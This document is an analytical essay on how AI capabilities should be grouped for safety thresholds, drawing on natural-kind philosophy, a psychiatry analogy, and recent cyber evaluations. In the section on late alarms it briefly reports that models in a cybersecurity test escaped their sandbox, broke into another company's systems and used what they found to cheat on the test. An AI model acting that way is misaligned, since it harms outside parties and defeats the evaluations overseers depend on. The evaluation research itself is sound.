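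An evaluator who asks whether code repair and laboratory troubleshooting use "the same mechanism" has the same difficulty. Rai and colleagues had to choose how many connections to keep in each circuit, and a different cut-off could change how much two tasks appear to share. But if switching off certain components halves a model's score on one task and leaves the other unchanged, that result doesn't depend on convention. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of Craver's problem by reporting the size of such effects instead of stating whether two tasks share a mechanism.

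Craver also raises a regress, which Slater develops in *Natural Kindness* (2014). The mechanisms that maintain one person's liver cells are physically separate from those in another person's liver. To classify both sets of cells as one kind, a biologist has to classify the mechanisms as one kind, which again requires an account of kinds. The same question arises for two separately trained models, because they have different parameters and can at most contain mechanisms of the same type.

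Slater argues that a homeostatic mechanism is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a category to be useful. A thermostat keeps a guest room at a steady temperature only while it has power, so guests can't count on a warm room if the wiring is unreliable. The owner could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then the guests would depend on the robot. A mechanism isn't always necessary because the members of a species may stay similar enough for a doctor or conservationist to make predictions about them, even if natural selection is slowly making them diverge and no mechanism is keeping them alike.

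Slater therefore drops the mechanism and requires only stability, which comes in two sorts. In the first, an individual that has the properties tends to keep them. Prediction depends on the second, which Slater calls cliquish stability, where an individual that has some of the properties is likely to have the rest. Slater illustrates it with a group of five friends. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can guess that Sarah and Tim are there too, even if none of them stays long.

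This version suits an outside evaluator, who can test a model's answers but can't inspect its internals. Its weakness is that a pattern can hold for years and then fail without warning. Slater requires the pattern to be robust, which rules out a lucky run on a roulette wheel, but the evaluator needs some idea of the cause to judge whether a pattern will survive a change. If cyber skills had improved together only because every developer trained them together, the first company to train one separately would break the pattern.

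Khalidi also holds that causes connect a kind's properties, but he doesn't require a mechanism that maintains the cluster. On his account, a kind has core properties that produce its other properties. Under the right conditions, gold's atomic number and the mass of its nuclei give rise to its colour, density and melting point, and nothing has to keep restoring those properties. A capability could have a similar structure if, for example, a general skill at noticing unexpected results produced success at both code repair and laboratory troubleshooting. Improving that skill would then improve both, though practice at code repair might help only with code.

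Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's account leaves out many categories that scientists use successfully:

- Microbiologists usually place two microbes in the same species only if their DNA is at least about 70% similar by a standard laboratory measure. They have no theoretical reason for choosing 70%. They want stable categories that are easy to apply, and make no claim about what causes the similarity.
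- Biologists define some kinds by what the members do. Predators, for instance, have too little else in common to form the sort of cluster that Boyd describes.
- Some kinds include lasting differences as well as similarities, such as those between caterpillars and butterflies of the same species.

Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that Boyd's own account differs from the one most philosophers now have in mind, which says that natural kinds simply are these clusters. In 1991 Boyd made the claim only for "a number of" important kinds, so some of these counterexamples may not apply to his version.

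Ereshefsky and Reydon propose to judge a classification by its own aims. Its sorting rules should serve those aims, its aims or its rules should be open to empirical test, and it should not do worse than its rivals. Phenetics fails the first condition because, as Hull had pointed out, it aimed to avoid relying on theory but couldn't. These conditions also allow Ereshefsky and Reydon to reject some groupings that Dupré accepts. Dupré thinks it legitimate to class whales as fish, but they prefer "mammal" because it belongs to a more successful way of classifying animals.

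### Reynolds's proposal for general intelligence

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies Boyd's account to AI. It challenges Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of artificial general intelligence, with its ten equally weighted abilities, each tested once. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them together under stress. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to abilities that others depend on and check that a model's abilities last.

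The proposed weight for each ability is

weight = λg + (1 − λ)s

where g reflects how closely scores on that ability follow general intelligence in people, s is a judgement about how far other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. (Both g and s are scaled to add up to 1 across the ten abilities.) Reynolds's example gives 14% to reasoning, 6% to speed and 7% to long-term memory storage.

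Reynolds objects that equal weighting takes too few points from a system that can't store new memories, but Reynolds's example weights take even fewer. With full marks on everything else, the system would score 90% under equal weighting and 93% under the example weights. Reynolds offers these weights as a starting point and would revise them after experiments on AI systems, such as impairing one ability and measuring the damage to the others. Until then, the weights rest largely on human test scores, so they are open to the same doubt about whether human ability categories fit models.

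To measure whether a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses lasts, Reynolds proposes a profile stability index. The evaluator tests the model, retests it under changed conditions, and computes the correlation r between the original scores and each set of new ones. With n retests, the index is

r̄ = tanh[(arctanh r₁ + … + arctanh rₙ) / n]

index = (1 + r̄) / 2

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which is a standard step when averaging correlations, and tanh converts the average back. An index of 1 means that the pattern stayed the same, 0.5 means that the new pattern had no relation to the old one, and 0 means that it reversed. Here is an invented example with five abilities instead of ten:

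| Ability | First test | Questions reworded | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 | 42 | 70 |
| Knowledge | 70 | 33 | 40 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 31 | 60 |
| Working memory | 50 | 26 | 50 |
| Speed | 40 | 18 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 55 |

The retests correlate with the first test at 0.98 and 0.28. Applying arctanh gives 2.34 and 0.29, which average 1.31. Since tanh(1.31) is about 0.87, the index is (1 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.93. Reynolds suggests that 0.85 or more indicates a robust profile.

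That result is too favorable for a model that lost half its score on reworded questions. Reynolds anticipates this problem and requires a second number, which is the average of the retest scores, each expressed as a share of the original score and capped at 1. Here the shares are 0.50 and 0.92, which average 0.71.

The second retest shows a problem that the extra number doesn't solve. Removing the tools scrambled the model's profile, but the almost perfect correlation from the other retest hid this, because arctanh gives so much weight to correlations near 1. A plain average of the two correlations would have produced an index of 0.82. Even correlations of 0.999 and 0 give an index of 0.98. Reynolds recommends retests after delays of up to a week, which would make the problem worse by pushing the index towards 1, since a model whose parameters don't change should answer a fresh question much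 the same next week as today.

The index also measures the less useful of Slater's two sorts of stability. A box containing a calculator, a dictionary and a stopwatch would keep the same strengths and weaknesses indefinitely, but nobody could predict the dictionary's quality from the calculator's. A stable profile is therefore no evidence that the abilities form a cluster.

Two other indices come closer to Boyd's mechanisms. One measures whether a model retains what someone taught it several days earlier, and the other measures whether it makes fewer errors over repeated attempts. Reynolds multiplies all three indices and takes the cube root, so one weak result lowers the combined score more than it would lower a plain average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55 instead of 0.67.

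Reynolds reports no results from real models, and the paper's graphs use illustrative data. Reynolds makes four predictions but does not test them. One is that when two systems have similar scores, the more stable one will do better in practical use within six months. The suggested thresholds are provisional.

Even if the predictions are correct, the proposal would suit measures of general intelligence better than safety thresholds. Reynolds would require closer review only of systems that are both capable and stable, and would score them with their tools impaired or removed. But an attacker would keep the tools, and could do a lot of damage with a capability that worked one time in ten.

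### Three tests for a capability category

Boyd's account and the replies to it suggest three tests for any proposed category of capabilities:

1. Do its tasks rise and fall together across models? General ability makes almost any two tasks correlate, so the evaluator should remove its effect or compare models of similar size and age.
2. Does intervening on a shared mechanism move the tasks together? The evaluator can ablate part of a model, or train it on one of the tasks, and check whether the other tasks in the category change more than tasks outside it.
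3. Do results on some of the tasks predict the rest? The evaluator should use models that played no part in forming the category, and check that the category improves on predictions from general ability alone.

A category can pass one test and fail another. Skills with separate mechanisms will improve together if every developer trains them together, so a category that groups them passes the first test but fails the second. If a correlation found in last year's models disappears in this year's, the category fails the third test.

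#### Cyber capability

Suppose the category contains finding unknown software flaws, writing programs that exploit them, moving through a network unnoticed, and writing deceptive emails to employees. The evidence on the first test is indirect. Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark rankings suggests that subject labels in general are only slightly informative. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" in both cybersecurity and biology, but general ability could explain those ratings, so they don't show that cyber skills form a separate cluster.

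On the second test, Rai et al. and Goudarzi et al. developed suitable methods but did not apply them to cyberattacks. An evaluator could ablate the components that are most active when a model looks for flaws, then compare how much this impairs exploit writing and ordinary programming. If it impaired both equally, the mechanism would be one for programming in general. Writing deceptive emails might well depend on different components, since it requires persuasion more than code.

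On the third test, SWE-Bench can't confirm whether skill at ordinary software work predicts skill at security, because it includes no security projects. For a direct test, an evaluator could predict how well new models move through a network, first from general ability alone and then from general ability plus their scores at finding flaws. If adding those scores didn't reduce the prediction error, a good result at finding flaws would be little evidence about the rest of the category.

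#### An internal cluster

Bhandari and colleagues' communities of skills have not passed these tests either. They studied three closely related models, which is too few for the first and third tests. On the second test, training the matching modules gave no clear gain over training random ones.

Much narrower groups do better on the second test. In nearly all of Rai and colleagues' pairs of task variants, such as adding two numbers and adding three, at least one variant's circuit also worked on the other. Often only one of the two circuits did, as we would expect on Khalidi's account if one variant uses a core mechanism and the other needs something extra. But these categories are so small that an evaluator would need thousands of them to cover what a leading model can do.

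#### When a harm category fails

Suppose that cyber capability fails all three tests, so that finding flaws, deceiving employees and moving through networks don't rise and fall together, share a mechanism, or predict one another. Any of them could still help someone shut down a hospital's computers. In this respect the category resembles "predator", since lions and crocodiles hunt in quite different ways but both endanger antelopes.

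Testing a few skills would reveal something about the others if they formed a kind, but when the skills fail these tests, evaluators have to test each one, because a weak result on one is no reassurance about the rest. Suppose three unrelated skills could each cause the harm alone, and each has a 10% chance of being dangerously strong in a new model. The chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The calculation changes if an attack needs all three, because a model that lacked one couldn't carry out the attack alone, although a person or another program might supply the missing skill.

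A harm category supports inferences from a skill to its consequences, whereas the three tests check inferences from one skill to another. Part of the inference to consequences is trivial, because everything in the cyber category can by definition help with an attack. The useful information is in the threat model, which specifies which skills lead to serious damage, when used by whom, and at what level. Evaluators can check those claims, for example by testing whether novices with the model's help can complete the steps that used to stop them. If they still can't, the threat model is wrong about that skill, even if the skill belongs to a cluster that passes the three tests.

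## Deciding which classification governs: the arguments and the precedent of psychiatry

When a developer attaches a threshold to a heading, someone has to decide whether it names a harm, a human ability or a cluster found inside the model. Researchers and developers disagree, and some expect the choice to matter less as models improve. Psychiatrists have had to make a similar choice and have had two classifications side by side since 2009.

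### Internal groupings and new words

The main advantage of an internal taxonomy is that it may predict which tasks will improve together, even when experts classify them separately. Kang and colleagues' success in choosing training examples is some evidence for this. An internal taxonomy could also include abilities that no expert had thought to list.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give a general reason to expect such abilities. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, so some machine concepts have no human word. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, a top player, and went on to win. It may have recognised a pattern that people had never noticed. Researchers later extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four world-class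 grandmasters.

Familiar words can also mislead. OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. They also show how to teach a model a new word by training only the numbers that represent the word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One of their words controls the length of the model's answers, and another stands for the model's own idea of a good answer.

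The argument supports an internal taxonomy less than it might seem. Hewitt and colleagues want words at an intermediate level of detail, and they doubt that a complete map of a model's circuits would explain it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words could probably describe any new concept at length, but they object that long descriptions are cumbersome and that a short word like "house" can combine with others to make "houseboat" or "courthouse". Brevity matters in conversation, but the definition of a threshold can run to several sentences without causing trouble.

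Regulators would also have to understand any new word. Even some of the world's best chess players needed teaching to learn AlphaZero's concepts. The vocabulary argument is therefore a good reason to look for unlisted capabilities and to distrust familiar labels, but a weaker reason to add new words to a safety framework, because a name for an ability doesn't specify what anyone could do with it.

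### Human abilities and tests made for AI

Google DeepMind's taxonomy of ten faculties and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains both start from human abilities. Their great advantage is that people can understand the results. A minister who reads that a system plans better than 90% of adults but learns worse than most has some idea of what to expect from it, but wouldn't if given a score on "cluster 7". Some thresholds also compare models with people, such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

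The best reply is that human tests may lack measurement invariance, so a person and a model with the same score may not have the same ability. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by comparing people and models directly on a job, such as engineering. But they then give up the ability categories, because they are testing job performance rather than an ability.

Others would write new tests for AI systems instead of borrowing human ones. The main argument is the same doubt about invariance, which *Position* and *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* both raise. New tests could also look for weaknesses that people rarely have. For example, Hewitt and colleagues mention prompts in which changing one meaningless word completely changes the model's response.

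However, someone still has to decide what each new test measures and which tests belong together. A sensible way to do this is to follow Hernández-Orallo's rule and ask whether any conceivable system could have one ability without the other. The answer still depends on an expert's sense of what is conceivable, and a score on the resulting test couldn't justify any safeguard without a threat model.

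### Harm categories

OpenAI and Google DeepMind put harm first when they set thresholds, and the best argument for doing so is that danger depends on the world outside the model. If every seller of synthetic DNA began screening orders effectively, a model's advice on making a virus would become less dangerous, but a taxonomy based only on the model could not reflect the change.

Harm categories have the opposite weakness, because a threat model covers only the routes to harm that someone has imagined. Despite centuries of expert play, Go players did not expect AlphaGo's move, and a model might similarly combine skills in a way that no security expert has considered. Developers can add a category once someone discovers such a route, but the existing categories do little to help them find it. They could start their search from an unexplained internal cluster or an unexpected jump in scores.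 This is a reason to investigate internal clusters alongside harm categories, but not to replace the thresholds.

### Whether the groupings will converge

The choice might matter less if all good models came to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they are moving in that direction. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same apple, and models that learn enough from either images or text may come to represent the world similarly.

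Huh and colleagues measure agreement between two models by finding, for each item in a set, the k other items that each model represents as most similar to it. They count how many items appear on both models' lists, divide by k, and average over the set. If k is 10 and the two lists for an item share three entries, the item scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Two unrelated models would usually score much lower, for example about 0.01 with 1,000 items and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or large unexplained differences.

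They suggest several causes. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, and a larger model is more likely to find the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. They add a mathematical argument about models that learn which observations occur close together. Under idealised conditions, such a model represents observations a and b so that

similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

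Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If a and b each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.2% of the time, they occur together 20 times as often as they would if they were independent, and the logarithm is about 3. If pictures and sentences both record the same events without losing anything, these probabilities are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities.

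Real observations do lose information. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". As expected from the argument, more detailed captions increased agreement between language and vision models. Colours are a favourable case because models learn similarities between them from either text or images that roughly match the ones people see.

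Later work disagrees about how far the convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retested the hypothesis with calibrated scores and found that larger models' representations still matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but that calibration largely removed the increase on a broader measure of similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the calibration itself can cause this loss when researchers use the highest score over many layers. It therefore remains unclear whether models converge on more than which items are neighbours.

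The answer would affect how much of one model's internal taxonomy could be reused for another. The taxonomies of two models might both group code repair with tracing a network fault, while only one placed either task near laboratory troubleshooting. An evaluator could then reuse the narrow groups but would have to redraw the broad headings.

Agreement about inputs may also reveal little about abilities. Usama and Chang studied models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found the strongest convergence on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

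Even if models converge with each other, they may not converge on human categories. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains and models share the same ideal representation, larger models and those trained on more kinds of task should match brain activity more closely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that any convergence towards human-like representations could arise partly because researchers often try to build systems that think like people. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen. They think it seemed to narrow while models were approaching human performance, but that models that surpass people will do things people don't yet know how to do.

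If models' internals converged completely, nobody would have to redraw an internal taxonomy for each new model. Harm categories would still be necessary, because the danger would still depend on facts outside the models.

### Psychiatry's manual and the search for mechanisms

Psychiatrists in the United States diagnose patients using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which groups disorders by symptoms. The third edition, published in 1980, gave explicit criteria for each disorder so that two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would make the same diagnosis. Many people expected researchers to find the biological causes later and replace the criteria with laboratory tests.

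Phillips, Frances and colleagues (2012), in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, debated what to do when this had not happened. One of them, Michael First, observed that 30 years of intensive work had not produced a single biological marker or gene useful in making a psychiatric diagnosis. He blamed mainly the complexity of the problem, but also the manual, because researchers had looked for the gene for schizophrenia or the circuit for depression as if each diagnosis were one disease.

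Cuthbert and Insel (2013) explain in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* that disorders defined by symptoms don't match mechanisms one to one. Fear circuits are involved in several disorders, while major depression involves many mechanisms, including those for seeking rewards and regulating emotion. A drug that acts on one mechanism may therefore help only some of the patients with a given diagnosis. Because the diagnostic manual's categories had become the standard for research grants and drug trials, researchers had largely excluded biological findings that didn't fit them. An AI developer that reported results only under its existing headings could similarly overlook a cluster in the model's internals.

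Cuthbert and Insel worked at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009. Researchers using this system start from functions that the brain evolved to carry out and study how each can go wrong. The system began with five domains: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, and arousal. Researchers study each function across its whole range, so they are as interested in a complete lack of fear as in too much of it. They can measure each function at several levels, including genes, circuits, behaviour and what people report about themselves. NIMH designed the system for research, not for diagnosing patients.

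The domains came partly from expert discussion. NIMH held a workshop of about 30 to 40 experts for each one, and Kirmayer and Crafa (2014), in *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, point out that the DSM's categories had come from similar discussions. They also object that mental disorder depends on a person's social world as well as on brain circuits. What counts as healthy functioning depends partly on what that person's surroundings demand. The argument for harm categories is similar, because there too, facts about the inside of the system can't settle the classification alone.

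### One manual or two

The contributors to the 2012 debate disagreed about whether one manual could serve both clinicians and researchers. Owen Whooley attributed the conflict between the two groups to their different aims, since researchers look for general rules while clinicians want to know what will work for a particular patient. Joel Paris recommended separating the two uses, because a clinician has a few minutes to reach a diagnosis and a researcher can spend much longer on precise measurements. Joseph Pierre agreed that one manual could not do both jobs, and added that psychiatrists should revise diagnoses after they discover causes, not in the hope that new diagnoses will lead to discoveries.

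Allen Frances, who led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, preferred a single manual that everyone could use to communicate, even if it was not the best at any one job. He had once hoped to add a scale for measuring dimensions of personality and brought together the supporters of all the rival scales, but they couldn't agree because each remained attached to their own. A regulator who asked AI researchers for one internal taxonomy might meet similar disagreement, since some group tasks by gradients, some by features and some by attention heads.

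*Why Psychiatric Research Must Abandon Traditional Diagnostic Classification* (Hengartner and Lehmann, 2017) argues against using the DSM in research. The manual lists ten personality disorders, but statistical analysis reduces them to three to five factors. The diagnoses are also unstable over time in people whose underlying traits hardly change. Besides RDoC, the paper recommends the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, which groups symptoms by how they occur together, much as score clusters group tasks.

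A flawed diagnostic category can help psychiatrists choose treatments even while it holds back research. Hengartner and Lehmann doubt that a classification can be useful in the clinic if it impedes the search for better treatments. But psychiatrists have to treat their current patients with what is known now, and Cuthbert and Insel, who also want to replace the categories eventually, acknowledge that treatments for several major classes of disorder already help many people.

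### What RDoC has delivered

RDoC, which now has six domains, has given researchers a shared framework for studying functions that cut across diagnoses. The German Center for Mental Health, for example, included measures of these domains in a proposed common dataset. *Psychometric validation of research domain criteria, general health, and clinical-psychosocial parts* reports that the domains fitted people's data very well, but only after the researchers dropped the weakest items and adjusted the model.

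It has not yet produced the tests that psychiatrists hoped for. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, note that psychiatric disorders still lack well-established biological markers. They also checked the RDoC domains against 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, building their models on 37 maps and testing them on the rest. One model sorted the maps by domain. Another used factor analysis to find eight groups, along with a general factor for activity common to most tasks.

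The model whose groups came from the data generally fitted better, including on maps that Quah and colleagues had held back. Maps that RDoC places under cognition were spread across several groups. The general factor was important, since adding one improved the RDoC model too, and the data-driven model did unexpectedly badly on the held-back maps without one. AI models' benchmark scores also have a large general component.

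Clinicians need results that hold for individual patients, and there is less evidence at that level. Quah, Madsen and colleagues (2025), in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, describe the domain structure as largely unvalidated against individuals' brain images. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* also notes that the domains have clear ties to brain circuits but no clear link to DSM symptoms.

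### A classification drawn from brain data

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, compared the DSM and RDoC with a classification that they derived from 18,155 brain imaging studies. They recorded which of 118 brain structures each study reported as active and which of 1,683 terms for mental functions appeared in its text. They then used 70% of the studies to build the classification:

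1. Compute the pointwise mutual information between every term and every structure, to find pairs that occur in the same studies more often than chance would predict.
2. Cluster structures with similar terms into circuits.
3. Attach to each circuit the terms most closely associated with it, and keep the number of terms that gives the best predictions between terms and structures on another 20% of the studies.

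The last 10%, or 1,816 studies, provided a final test of how well brain activity predicted mental functions. For the main comparison, Beam and colleagues used six domains: memory, reward, cognition, vision, language and manipulation. The memory domain also included emotion, which became a separate domain when they asked for eight. Cognition combined terms for self-control and emotion in a way that matched no single RDoC domain. They also translated the DSM and RDoC into lists of terms and mapped each list onto the brain, so that they could compare all three:

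| Property | What it measures | Result with six data-driven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | How well activity in new studies predicts the functions they discuss | The data-driven classification beat both RDoC and the DSM |
| Modularity | How much more alike studies are within a domain than between domains | The data-driven classification and the DSM both beat RDoC |
| Generalisability | How closely single studies resemble their domain's typical pattern | The data-driven classification and RDoC both beat the DSM |

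The gains in reproducibility were modest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the data-driven classification beat RDoC by between 0.019 and 0.073 and the DSM by between 0.032 and 0.111, with 99.9% confidence. When Beam and colleagues replaced their simple statistical model with neural networks, the advantages no longer met that strict standard, though they met weaker ones. RDoC's poor result on modularity is also a warning that experts can try to base categories on the brain and still draw worse boundaries than those based on symptoms.

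The comparison somewhat favoured the new classification, because Beam and colleagues built it from the same kind of link between terms and brain structures that they then tested. Using new studies guards against overfitting, but the DSM was still never meant to predict where the brain is active. The new classification also depends on psychologists' vocabulary, since its 1,683 terms came from existing lists, including RDoC. The scanners limit it as well. Recordings from rodents distinguish positive from negative emotion within the amygdala, which the six-domain version assigns to a single circuit.

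Above all, none of the tests used patients' outcomes. Beam and colleagues say that a classification meant for psychiatric disease should also help predict how patients will fare and which treatment they need. Similarly, a taxonomy of AI capabilities based on model internals could predict a model's scores better than harm categories do but be a worse basis for deciding when to add safeguards.

### Using two classifications together

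Psychiatry's experience suggests that two classifications can coexist when each serves a different decision. A psychiatrist uses the DSM to choose a treatment, and a researcher can use RDoC to choose whom to study and what to measure. An AI developer could likewise set thresholds by harm and use internal clusters to choose which tests to repeat when a model changes. Applying Pierre's advice, the developer would redraw the thresholds only after a discovery about mechanisms had proved useful for setting them.

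This arrangement works only if someone maintains the link between the two classifications. According to First, NIMH gave priority to domains that researchers could relate to symptoms listed in the DSM, yet the link remained unclear. Suppose a company's interpretability researchers found a shared mechanism for code repair and laboratory troubleshooting. The discovery would improve safety only if the people who run the biological tests heard about it and knew which tests to repeat. A team has to be responsible for maintaining the link, because neither group needs it for its own daily work.

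AI evaluators can experiment on models far more freely than psychiatrists can on people, so they may find out much sooner which mechanisms matter for which skills. But they will have to recheck those findings for each new model, and a developer may release one within months. Human brains change very slowly, so a link between a circuit and a symptom should still hold for the next generation of patients.

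## Tracking dangerous capabilities when the groupings disagree

A developer that sets thresholds by harm and uses internal clusters to choose its tests can still overlook a dangerous change. If separate teams test biology and cyber, neither may notice that one skill is improving the model's performance in both. An internal cluster could reveal the common cause, but it has no threshold attached, and outsiders can't examine it without the model's parameters. Clusters based on test scores depend on results from earlier models, so they may miss a skill that none of those models had.

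### An alarm that comes too late

Take the eight tasks again, and suppose that a model succeeds at 90% of group X, recalling technical facts, and 30% of group Y, finding and fixing faults. Biology and cyber each contain two tasks from each group, so the model averages 0.60 in both, below an alarm set at 0.75. The developer then trains it on ordinary debugging, which happens to improve everything in group Y:

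| | Before training | When the averages reach the alarm | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Group Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Biology average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Cyber average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Real project that needs both X and Y | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Both harm categories cross the alarm threshold together, although nobody trained the model on biology. The last row multiplies the two success rates, which assumes they are independent. That assumption matters little here because, however the two are related, the chance of succeeding at both is between 0.20 and 0.30 before the training and between 0.60 and 0.70 after it.

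The alarm also comes late, because the chance of completing the project has already doubled by the time the averages reach 0.75. The average gives recall and fault-finding equal weight, but the model was already good at recall and was limited by its poor fault-finding. If the project had two separate faults to fix, the chance of success would rise from 0.08 to 0.44 while the averages rose by only a third.

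An evaluator who tracked group Y directly, using only ordinary debugging tasks, could set an alarm at 0.45, when the chance of completing the one-fault project is about 0.41. Harmless tasks are also safer to run. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

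The early warning would be false for biology if the two subjects did not share a mechanism. Training on debugging would then raise the cyber average to 0.80 and leave the biology average at 0.60. If the warning automatically required new safeguards for biology, the developer would add them unnecessarily, but if it required a retest, the developer would only run one unneeded round of tests. Suppose a round costs $200,000 and missing a dangerous model would cost $100 million. Retesting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of catching such a model exceeds 0.2%.

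The opposite error is more serious. If the mechanisms were separate and a developer trained a model on laboratory troubleshooting alone, the model's debugging scores would stay flat while it became more dangerous. Regular biological tests are therefore still necessary, even if debugging scores have predicted their results well.

### Where Claude's cyber skill came from

Anthropic's account of its own models resembles the example. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it offered only to selected partners because of its skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill. They attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at repairing flaws as well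 as exploiting them. The improvement was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative blog post written without inside information, offers a different explanation. Its author suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Cyberattacks suit this method because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. The author also notes that the model improved most at cyber tasks, then at software engineering, and less at most other things.

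That pattern doesn't settle the question, since skill carried over from programming could also produce it. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement is better evidence than an outsider's guess. But "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on closely related work, such as finding and patching flaws.

If the skill came from better programming, harmless coding tests could have given some warning. If it came from practice at attacks, those tests might have given none, but the developer would have known about the new training tasks beforehand. A developer can cover both possibilities by retesting whenever coding scores jump and whenever it adds a new kind of training task. The blog post also suggests that Anthropic could easily have turned its safety tests into training tasks. Doing so would strengthen the dangerous skill and spoil the tests.

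### How fast cyber skills are growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides outside measurements. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

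METR's results for ordinary software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to the figure for cyber. The match could be due to a shared skill or to rapid progress at everything. The cyber estimate is also uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models succeed at nearly all of them.

The estimate also depends on the computing budget, which AISI had limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, the task length for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A test with a small budget could therefore place a model below a threshold that a well-funded attacker could get it to cross.

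When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it found continued improvement on self-contained challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these simulations, with 32 and 7 steps, that require a model to chain different skills. Small gains in each skill can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. A model that completes each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time finishes the attack 19% of the time, but at 99% per step it finishes 72% of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, so their rise is probably less steep. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

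### OpenAI's decision about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after tests over the previous few days showed significant gains in cybersecurity and agentic coding, which is programming that a model carries out by itself over many steps. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

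On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of skill at turning known software flaws into attacks. The model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

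Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", Astra had stricter safeguards during the 25 days that confirmation took. Coding and cyber capabilities rose together, which fits the example of a shared skill, but OpenAI did not report whether one caused the other.

The case also shows how quickly the tests for a harm category can become too easy to be useful. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when Mythos Preview came out, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure its skill at this. ExploitBench was a response to that gap. In May, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, and less than four months later Astra had a perfect score.

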